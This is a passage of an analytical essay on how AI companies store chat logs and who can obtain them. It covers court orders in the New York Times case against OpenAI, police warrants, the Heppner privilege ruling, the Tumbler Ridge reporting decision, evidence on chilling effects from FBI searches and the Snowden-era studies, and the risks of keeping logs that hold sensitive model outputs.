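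Washington's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that text messages a county prosecutor sent from his own phone were public records if he sent them as part of his job. The court let him search the phone himself and hand over the relevant messages with a sworn statement. This protected his personal conversations but left him in charge of evidence about his own conduct. The same arrangement would be a weak check on a minister who used a personal chatbot account for official business.

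Employees have the strongest claim to privacy when they suspect their own company of wrongdoing. A safety researcher might ask the company's model whether the company must report a test result to a regulator, or how the law protects whistleblowers. If managers can read the log, they may learn of a complaint before the regulator does. Having people who do not report to those managers review the log would reduce this risk, but a cautious employee would still ask elsewhere.

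Officials' logs also contain information about people who never used the system. A caseworker who pastes a benefit claimant's letter into a chatbot is doing public work, but the claimant's illness and debts are still private. An agency can remove the letter and release the caseworker's instructions to show how it handled the claim.

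## Privacy, and how courts and police obtain stored conversations

Most people whose conversations an AI company stores are ordinary users whom nobody has any reason to investigate. Their conversations can still reach other people without being stolen. A court can order the company to keep the conversations and give some of them to strangers, as happened to ChatGPT users in 2025. Police can get a conversation with a warrant, and a company can also send it to them without being asked.

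### What a conversation reveals

A search history is mostly a list of short phrases, and a reader has to guess what prompted them. If the engineer at the water company searched for "employment tribunal time limit", she might be in a dispute with her employer or helping a friend. If she asked a chatbot instead, she would probably explain what her manager had said, what medication she was taking and how little she would settle for. She might also paste in her manager's emails. Her employer's lawyers would want to read that log, which would contain her side of the story, other people's messages and the model's assessment of her case.

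Companies often try to protect users by de-identifying conversations, or removing names, contact details and account numbers. The details that remain can still identify someone. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Two New York Times reporters traced number 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people with the surname Arnold. Neither search identified her on its own, but few people would have made both. Identifying her also linked her to the other searches under that number, including one for "numb fingers".

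Conversations contain more of these clues, and language models make it cheaper to use them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) tested models on comments by 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess at personal details such as location, income or sex was right about 85% of the time. Such details don't name someone, but they quickly narrow down who it could be. For example, a town of 50,000 people might have 4,000 women in their thirties, and perhaps two of them are pump engineers.

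A conversation can contain private information even when nobody knows who wrote it. OpenAI (2025) told a court that its de-identification process was not designed to remove medical details, financial information or confidential source code. If an engineer anonymously describes a workplace dispute, a stranger might learn nothing about her, but her manager would recognise the account at once.

### The New York Times case against OpenAI

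The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of Times articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, which a federal court in New York is handling together. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, but OpenAI was still deleting some of them because it had promised to remove chats from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting them.

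On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep every output log it would normally have deleted and store them separately. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order applied even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

The order left individual users with less protection than large organisations, even when they asked about something as private as a divorce. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered people using the free version of ChatGPT, individual subscribers, small teams, and software developers without zero data retention. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, which OpenAI sells to large organisations and universities, or developers with zero data retention,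 whose prompts OpenAI had never stored.

Wang refused OpenAI's request to reconsider, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, then refused to overrule her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the chats that remained would make infringement look rarer than it was. But many other users must have deleted chats because they were private, and OpenAI had to keep those too.

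The two sides later agreed to end the order. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Wang approved the agreement on October 9, 2025, ending OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Someone in Ohio who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have expected it to be gone by the end of July, but in late October OpenAI said it was still storing some data from April to September. It said only a small legal and security team could open that data.

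#### The 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of stored conversations, and in May 2025 they proposed one of more than 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million while reserving the right to ask for more. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out deleted and temporary chats. So although the May order had preserved deleted chats, this sample did not give the publishers access to them.

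The two sides then disputed the terms of their agreement. The publishers expected to receive all 20 million conversations, while OpenAI said it had meant to search them and hand over the relevant ones. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and in December she refused to reconsider.

OpenAI objected that nearly all of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers. Using the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations involved their work, the sample would contain:

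20,000,000 × 0.001% = 200 relevant conversations

20,000,000 × 0.006% = 1,200 relevant conversations

OpenAI proposed to find the relevant conversations by searching for keywords and for strings of words that matched the publishers' articles. For everything else, classifiers could count how people used ChatGPT without anyone reading the conversations. The company also complained of a double standard, because the court had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models. The users whose chats were in the sample had no say in the case.

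Wang answered that the other conversations were relevant to OpenAI's own defence. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles was lawful partly because people use ChatGPT for so many other purposes, and the publishers were entitled to test that claim. This is a good reason to let them study ordinary conversations, but a weaker reason to give them the full text of 20 million when classifiers might have been enough to test the claim.

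On January 5, 2026, Stein upheld the orders. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. He relied on three protections: reducing the sample from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by court order who could see the material and how they could use it.

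OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court stopped the wholesale disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than the people on those calls, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. On this reasoning, a company weakens its users' privacy claims by routinely storing their conversations. Stein also said OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of getting evidence.

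#### Redactions, further orders and claims of deletion

OpenAI had delivered a first version of the sample in December 2025. The publishers say that OpenAI had used an AI tool to black out more than 19 billion items (News Plaintiffs, 2026). At a hearing, Wang put the number of conversations at about 15.4 million, an average of more than 1,200 redactions per conversation. OpenAI thought that removing names alone left too much private material, but the heavier redaction left the publishers with little to analyse. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions a week later.

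In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that the conversations predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023 for its own tests. Users would not have seen these copies in their chat histories.

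In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace about 5% of the sample. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). If the publishers are right, some users' deleted chats did disappear, but only because OpenAI failed to obey the court, which users can't count on happening again.

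Other companies may not resist as hard. In a separate copyright case brought by music publishers, Anthropic agreed to produce a sample of five million prompts and answers. A promise to delete chats therefore applies only if no court has ordered otherwise, and most companies state this in their terms.

### How police get conversations

In the United States, OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order or similar demand before it gives police information about an account, such as the user's name. For the text of conversations, it requires a warrant or its equivalent. Investigators can often issue a subpoena without asking a judge, but a warrant needs a judge's approval and probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. OpenAI makes an exception for emergencies. Anthropic likewise requires valid legal process unless it believes that disclosure could prevent imminent physical harm or death,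 and it generally tells users about requests for their data. Private litigants can also subpoena OpenAI, so the other side in a divorce or a business dispute might try to get someone's chats.

In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known American warrant asking OpenAI for a ChatGPT user's data. Federal agents were investigating the administrator of child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts, including one about a meeting between Sherlock Holmes and a Star Trek character. The agents asked OpenAI for details of the person who had entered those prompts, and OpenAI gave them some data. By then they had largely identified him from what he had told the undercover agent about his life. Police usually ask for a known suspect's records, but these agents asked who had written a harmless prompt, which a company can answer only if it keeps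 a searchable log of the text.

The companies' published figures suggest that such requests are still rare but growing quickly. Numbers in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data, where it has published that figure.

| Company and period | Account data only | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
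| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Government requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in 18 months. Even so, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 794 government requests of all kinds in the first half of 2026, less than one for every million of the roughly one billion people who used its products each week. Anthropic received seven requests to preserve data for 29 accounts. Police can use these requests to stop a company from deleting evidence while they apply for a warrant.

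The companies send far more reports to the authorities than they receive requests from them. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse material. US law requires companies to report such material when they become aware of it. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports, of which 12,614 came from matching files with known illegal images, a method much more reliable than judging from someone's words whether they are about to hurt people.

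### Whether chats with an AI are privileged

American law protects some communications even from a valid warrant. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential exchanges between clients and lawyers about legal advice, and the work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, had to decide whether either protection applied to conversations with Claude.

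Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, used the consumer version of Claude to work on his defence after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The FBI then searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the conversations, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026). Heppner's lawyers argued that the government should not be allowed to use the documents.

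Rakoff ruled against Heppner in February 2026. According to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026), he found that attorney-client privilege did not apply because the conversations were not confidential, and that they were not protected work product because Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to have them. On confidentiality, he cited Anthropic's privacy policy, in which the company told users that it collected their prompts and might disclose them to the authorities. A company's terms for keeping logs can therefore affect its users' legal rights.

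The ruling is narrower than some commentators claimed. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that Rakoff applied long-standing principles and did not hold that using AI automatically gives up privilege. The result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI-assisted work of a woman representing herself in a civil case. The court treated ChatGPT as a tool she had used to prepare her case and found that using it did not amount to showing her work to the other side.

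These are early decisions by trial courts, and other judges don't have to follow them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants a new protection, and said in a post that Willison quotes that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". The comparison has a drawback for AI companies, because doctors and therapists owe their patients duties that a chatbot company does not, and in many places they may or must warn someone if a patient threatens to kill.

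### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

The Wall Street Journal reported that the shooter had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company decided that the conversations did not meet its standard for a report, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it did not contact the police until after the shooting.

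The logging, the classifier and the human review all worked, but the decision about disclosure failed, or perhaps the standard behind it did. Someone planning an attack months ahead may never give a chatbot a date or a target, and a standard that requires an imminent threat would exclude many such people. The ban also did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI found a second account only after the police had released the shooter's name.

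Nobody can say whether a report would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns and later returned them to their owner. A report from OpenAI could have added to what officers knew, or it could have led only to another visit.

Canada's government summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, and later that month the company said it had relaxed its standard so that staff could report a user who had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the shooter's account under the new rules. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and help from mental health and behavioural experts in assessing difficult cases. Altman apologised to the town in April, and families of victims have sued the company.

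Anthropic's 2026 consumer privacy policy also lets it share users' conversations with police without a court order if it has a "good faith belief" that this is justified, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*. The policy does not apply to business accounts.

### The cost of reporting more people

The case for reporting the Tumbler Ridge account to police seems clearer now that everyone knows what its owner did. In June 2025 it was one of many OpenAI accounts whose users had written about violence. Some of those people were writing crime novels, and others were angry or unwell but would never have hurt anyone. A lower standard for reporting would have led OpenAI to report more of them too.

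Suppose that under a strict standard a company reports 1,000 people a year, 10 of whom are really planning an attack. Under a looser standard it reports 100,000 people, 40 of whom are planning one. These numbers are invented, but they show how to judge a change in the standard:

Additional attackers reported: 40 − 10 = 30

Additional innocent people reported: 99,960 − 990 = 98,970

The company would report about 3,300 more innocent people for each additional attacker. Some people would accept that to prevent a school shooting. But police would have to investigate about 275 reports a day, and they might act more slowly on reports about real attackers.

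A mistaken report can do lasting damage. In 2022, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times wrote about a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse wanted a doctor to see it. Google's software flagged the picture and the company reported him. Police used warrants to get his searches, location history, messages and photos before concluding that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore his account. Police usually have even less evidence when the report concerns something a person wrote.

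Companies make mistakes about their users. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate could be higher, since many people don't appeal. Most of the bans probably had nothing to do with violence. A wrongly banned user can appeal to the company, but someone visited by armed police because of a short story has no comparable remedy.

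Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's transparency page gives how many people the company has reported to police over possible violence, or what the police found. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the new standards are too strict or too loose. Publishing them would be a modest first step that companies could take before any law requires them to report.

A looser standard is easier to defend if the first response is less drastic than a police visit. Reviewers could, for instance, read earlier conversations or ask a mental health expert whether the user seems to be planning something. Reading earlier conversations would intrude further on the privacy of users who turn out to be innocent, but it would be better than sending officers because of one alarming message.

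### Legal safeguards or no record

Some lawyers think the existing safeguards are good enough. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, says the Times case is "not about making those user conversations public", but about letting experts analyse them. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, could not imagine the publishers' lawyers trying to identify anyone. They would gain little and could face court penalties.

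That is convincing for the 20 million conversations, but less so when the person asking for a conversation wants to know who wrote it, as police and former spouses usually do. The main safeguard against such requests is the need for a warrant or a valid subpoena, and Heppner's case shows how much the requester can use after getting one.

Kriger also argues the opposite, telling Bloomberg Law that companies with a real concern for privacy would not gather so much data. If no record exists, a judge does not have to weigh anyone's privacy against the needs of a lawsuit. The May 2025 order supports Kriger's point, since it covered chats that users had deleted but not the prompts of zero data retention customers, for whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve.

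But a company that keeps no logs cannot prevent other copies from existing. The FBI found Heppner's conversations in his home, so zero data retention at Anthropic would not have protected him. Without logs, users can also lose evidence they need. A family suing over a chatbot's advice to a suicidal relative needs the conversation as evidence, and the San Francisco father's records helped to clear him. A company without logs would also have trouble finding frauds and hacking campaigns that are visible only across many conversations.

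AI companies could give ordinary consumers more of the protection that large customers already have. They could delete most conversations within days, keeping only those that the user wanted to save or that a reviewer had good reason to investigate. A court could still order a company to stop deleting, as Wang did, but the company would then have days of old conversations to hand over instead of years. Investigators, however, could no longer search back through months of ordinary chats for a pattern they had missed. That loss would matter most for the most capable models, and much less for a chatbot that people consult about matters such as divorce.

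## Whether logging deters legitimate queries

The FBI's searches for Americans fell by 99.8% between 2021 and 2024, but most of that fall had little to do with fear, so it is poor evidence of an extreme chilling effect. Studies of the public have found smaller effects, which are hard to separate from ordinary changes in what people look up.

### Why the FBI searches less

The table shows the government's estimates of the FBI's U.S. person queries. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's review, and the 2025 figure comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

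| Year (December to November) | U.S. person queries | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

*FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022) explains that the FBI originally counted every search, so repeated searches for one person inflated its figures. In 2023 the government began counting each search term only once, and ODNI (2023) published the old and new figures side by side. The totals leave out searches through the participants filter, which the FBI did not record until 2025.

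About 96% of the fall in queries between 2021 and 2024 happened in the first year. One user's huge batches had inflated the 2021 total, but the 2022 total was still 86% below that of 2020. The most likely reason is the opt-in default, which would have reduced accidental searches even if staff weren't afraid of anything. The batches do, however, explain much of the 93% fall between the two halves of 2021. (The half-year figures add up to about 3.4 million, more than the annual total, so they probably come from the older count.)

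Searches fell by another 95% between 2022 and 2024, which the new default cannot explain. Some FBI and Justice Department staff told the Inspector General's office that they blamed paperwork, since a user has to write a justification and fill in a long form for a lawyer. Some blamed "audit fatigue", because the FBI's auditors and the department's lawyers both review every U.S. person query. Others thought that users feared discipline, and several had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail".

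These burdens matter more because many searches find nothing. According to an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, 38% of searches returned something in 2024 and 28% did in 2025. If each search required an hour of paperwork, an analyst in 2025 would have spent about three and a half hours on paperwork for every search that returned something.

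None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so; they had only heard that others were. This is weak evidence either way about whether fear deterred searches, partly because an employee might not want to admit to an inspector that they had avoided part of their job. ODNI attributes the low total for 2025 partly to "individual caution" in applying the reforms. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically analysed the causes.

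Some published figures suggest that fear was not the whole explanation. Searches about politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects, where a mistake would be most embarrassing, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used or approved 4,684 U.S. person search terms in 2022 and 7,724 in 2025, even though the Justice Department's lawyers check all of these agencies' terms too. So full auditing does not always deter searches. But staff at those agencies had been writing down their reasons for years, while FBI staff had to get used to several new rules at once.

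The rise in the FBI's searches in 2025 does not prove that its staff had become more confident. Searches run in batches increased by about 2,800 that year, which is more than the whole increase of 1,895, although the two counts may treat repeats differently. The extra searches also seem to have found little:

2024: 5,518 × 38% ≈ 2,100 searches that returned something

2025: 7,413 × 28% ≈ 2,080 searches that returned something

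If fear had been preventing many fruitful searches, a partial recovery should have produced more results. But a search that finds nothing can be useful, for example by showing that a suspect was not in contact with a foreign spy.

The FISA Court treated the fall in queries as a gain for Americans' privacy, while several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that the FBI could miss a threat. Both could be right. The department has also heard anecdotes about FBI staff reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. This may harm privacy, because staff may see more strangers' messages than a search would have shown, and the query log would have no record of it.

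The FBI plans to replace its old search system and could use the change to test whether paperwork deters searches. It could build the approval form into the new system at half of its offices first, while keeping audits and penalties the same everywhere. If searches rose only at those offices, the paperwork had probably been deterring them. If they did not, fear of auditors or discipline would become a more likely explanation.

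### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about the NSA and PRISM, its program for obtaining data from American internet companies. Because many people learned at about the same time that the government might be able to see what they did online, researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after the news.

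Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related terms on a government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". After the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, average monthly views fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

An average can fall because of a decline that began earlier, so Penney also fitted a trend to the data:

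views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013

The variable "after" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b is the monthly trend before June 2013, c is the sudden change in that month, and d is the change in the trend from then on. A chilling effect should make c negative, and one that grows over time should make d negative too.

Penney found a sudden drop of 995,085 views, or more than 30% of the views in May, but no significant change in the trend. The article on Hamas had distorted the data, because fighting in Gaza brought it 1.2 million views in July 2014 alone. Without that article, the sudden drop was just under 25%, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month before the drop to falling by about 26,000 a month after it. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on excluding one article. Excluding it was reasonable, but news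 events also affect views of the other articles.

Views of Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month, which leaves about 10 percentage points that the disclosures might explain. Penney also found that views of 30 of the most privacy-sensitive articles fell by 26%, compared with 19% for articles about security agencies and 2% for articles about infrastructure. Correcting for the dependence of each month's views on the previous month's reduced the fall for security agencies to 7% and barely changed the fall for sensitive articles.

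Wikipedia's parent organisation used Penney's research in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to criticise it. *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) found that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013 and 11 had theirs after the disclosures. Total views peaked in April. Salzberg also objected that Penney's method assumes a single change in June 2013, so it cannot detect one at any other time. Data up to November 2018 showed no long-term decline.

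The dates of the peaks are less damaging than they seem, because an article could have its busiest month during a war in 2012 and still lose nervous readers in June 2013. A bigger problem is that the four most popular articles were about Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan. People read about those countries for many reasons, and views of the Iran article had been falling since January 2012. Penney's group of 30 sensitive articles partly answers this objection, because it had less than a third of the views and its traffic still fell by about a quarter.

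In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney called Salzberg's analysis flawed. The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*. Some readers probably avoided sensitive articles in the summer of 2013, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and there is little reason to think it lasted for years.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google's data on the popularity of 282 search terms in eleven countries, with independent raters judging how sensitive each term was. American searches for terms that might interest the government fell by about 5%. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "gender reassignment", but people in other countries did.

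Penney points out that the Google data ended in December 2013, that Google had rescaled it, and that some people may have switched to another search engine. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called press reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration", but considered the change definite. Another researcher, Sören Preibusch, studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of the anonymous browser Tor, and found that people changed their behaviour immediately after the disclosures but that the changes "faded quickly".

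### What people tell chatbots

More recent research suggests that people worry about chatbot logs but still confide in chatbots. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, more sensitive than the contents of emails but less sensitive than phone conversations. Respondents were no more comfortable with others using the data when the purpose was to study AI risks or fight terrorism. Users may therefore not be reassured if an AI company explains that it keeps their chats to catch dangerous people.

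*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with women who had used AI to ask about sexual and reproductive health. Nine expressed concern about government access to their conversations. One imagined the authorities combining a question about abortion with an internet address in Texas, while another participant saw little risk in such questions. Because all the participants had used a chatbot, the interviews could not include women who had been too worried to try one, the most important group for a study of chilling effects.

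*Disclose with Care* (2026) reports an experiment in which 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with a chatbot that was interviewing them for research. Instead of holding back, many revealed more about themselves than they needed to. Participants who could edit the transcript afterwards with an AI's help removed some of this personal information without making their answers less useful. People who tell a chatbot too much could gain more from a chance to delete things than from a warning beforehand.

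*I, Robot?* (2025) includes a clearer account of self-censorship, the diary of someone who tried a personalised AI speech aid. Within two weeks the user was avoiding swearing, gossip and dark jokes, because the device logged every sentence and the user did not want the model to learn or repeat some of them. This is one person's experience with a device that recorded everyday speech, so it cannot show how common the problem is. It shows that people may censor themselves because of what a model might repeat, even if they do not fear the police.

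### Why the FBI's experience does not carry over

An FBI analyst who searches Section 702 data may read other people's private messages. Congress and the courts wanted the rules to stop some of those searches, so fewer searches can mean the rules are working. A person who asks a chatbot about a lump in their breast is asking about their own body. If logging deters the question, it protects nobody's privacy and may delay a visit to the doctor.

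The FBI analyst also has to fill in a form and wait for a lawyer, while logging usually requires no extra effort from a chatbot user. The fall in the FBI's searches is therefore a better guide to what would happen if an AI company required a written reason before answering. But the analyst has a professional duty to search when there is good reason, and supervisors who can encourage it. A worried patient can close the window without asking, and the company will never know what the question was.

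The Wikipedia and Google studies are closer to the patient's situation, but they measured a reaction to front-page news about secret government surveillance. A company usually describes its log in terms of service that few people read. Users who do not know about a log cannot be deterred by it, so its effect could be small until a court case or a leak makes the news. The effect could then be larger than it was on Google searches, because a conversation reveals more than a few search terms.

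Logging queries by an AI company's own staff could deter both misuse and legitimate work. The company wants to discourage an employee from using an unreleased model to plan a theft, but not a safety researcher from testing whether the model would help with one. Counting queries cannot distinguish these effects, so an evaluator has to find out which kinds of query disappeared.

### How an AI company could measure the effect

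The most convincing test would be a randomised experiment on real users. A company could show one group a banner saying how long it keeps conversations and who may read them, while a second group found the same facts only in the privacy policy. Neither group would be deceived, and only the prominence of the information would differ. The company could compare how often each group asked about illness, divorce, debt or trouble at work. To test the effect of the retention period itself, it could delete one group's chats sooner and tell that group.

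*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar design, in which researchers randomly assigned labels about the chatbot's tendency to flatter its users. The labels, which stayed above the chat window, changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. An experiment on logging should likewise measure what people ask, because users who say a notice makes them uncomfortable may still ask the same questions.

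Small laboratory studies are poorly suited to measuring whether logging deters legitimate queries. If researchers assign participants a sensitive subject, they cannot learn who would have avoided it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) makes a related point about survey experiments on political persuasion, which put people into conversations they might never have chosen and usually measure only one. An experiment on logging should also last for weeks, since people may get used to a logging notice or become more cautious as their logged history grows.

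It would need many participants. Suppose that 5% of conversations are about illness, and that a notice deters one in twenty of them, a fall similar to the one in Google searches. The share would drop from 5% to 4.75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, with one conversation per person, each group would need about:

7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.0475 × 0.9525) ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 116,000 people

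A university would struggle to recruit that many, but a large AI company could do it within a day.

The company would have to classify conversations by topic, including those of people who had been promised more privacy. It could reduce the intrusion by having software record only the topic. OpenAI used a similar method in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which linked users' survey answers to the results of automated classifiers without storing the conversations for the study.

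A comparison before and after a policy change would be cheaper. The court order of May 2025 made OpenAI keep even the deleted chats of ordinary ChatGPT users, but not those of Enterprise customers. Suppose the share of conversations about health fell by 8% among ordinary users, from 5% to 4.6%, and by 5% among Enterprise users, from 2% to 1.9%. The order could then account for only about 3 percentage points of the 8% fall. The end of the order that September would provide a second test, because a chilling effect should have weakened once users heard that OpenAI was deleting chats again.

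The dispute over Wikipedia shows how a comparison of enterprise and home users could go wrong. The two groups ask different questions, and their habits may change for different reasons. The researchers should check that both groups followed similar trends before the order, and choose the topics and dates before looking at the results. They should also run the same analysis on dates when nothing happened, because finding a "chilling effect" then would show that the method is unreliable.

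Neither design can show what happened to questions that users never typed. To find out, researchers would have to ask a sample of users a few weeks later whether they had withheld any questions and whether they had found the answers elsewhere.

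## Storing dangerous and confidential outputs

A stolen query log can do harm even if it contains no names. Powerful models write about software flaws, dangerous biology, trade secrets and unpublished research, and a full log stores all of it in one place. A thief who copies the log gets the model's answers without having to get past its safeguards or send queries that a classifier could flag.

### What a thief could find

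Dragos, an industrial security company, uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search its own products for unknown flaws. Those products protect the control systems of power grids, pipelines and water companies. If the engineer's employer used them, a log of Dragos's sessions might describe a flaw that Dragos had not yet fixed and that an attacker could use to get into the employer's pumps.

A log can also contain details that the AI company considers too dangerous to publish. For example, Anthropic left the research techniques out of its published biology cases, but at least some of those techniques were presumably in the stored activity it had searched.

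Good classifiers make the log of customers' conversations less dangerous, because a blocked exchange contains no harmful answer. The most dangerous material is therefore likely to be in the logs of people who may work without those safeguards, such as the company's own researchers. The company also has the best reasons to log these people's queries.

In a recent example, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

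Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details carried much less risk.

Locking away a report of a dangerous finding achieves little if the test transcripts stay in an ordinary log. The transcripts, their backups and any files the model saved might contain the model's calculations, its failed attempts and the attack that worked. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say how they store this material. They plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, so someone who stole the transcripts now could have months to use them, and longer against organisations that move more slowly.

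### How retention multiplies the loss

The amount of dangerous material in a log depends on how much the model produces and how long the custodian keeps it:

stored answers = dangerous answers per day × days kept

Suppose a model gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day:

30-day rule: 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 stored answers

Two-year rule: 1,000 × 730 = 730,000 stored answers

The daily number is invented, but both periods come from Anthropic's own rules.

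Under either rule the log eventually stops growing, because the company deletes as much each day as it adds. A litigation hold, a court's order to stop deleting evidence, removes that ceiling. OpenAI's hold in 2025 lasted 136 days. A hold of that length would increase the 30-day log to:

30,000 + 136 × 1,000 = 166,000 stored answers

These totals treat every answer as equally dangerous for as long as it exists. But a description of a software flaw loses most of its value to a thief once users have installed the fix, while instructions for making a toxin could still be dangerous decades later.

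### How AI conversations have leaked

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined the public websites of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open and fully control without a password. It contained more than a million log entries dating from January 6 onwards, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems in plain text. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed off access.

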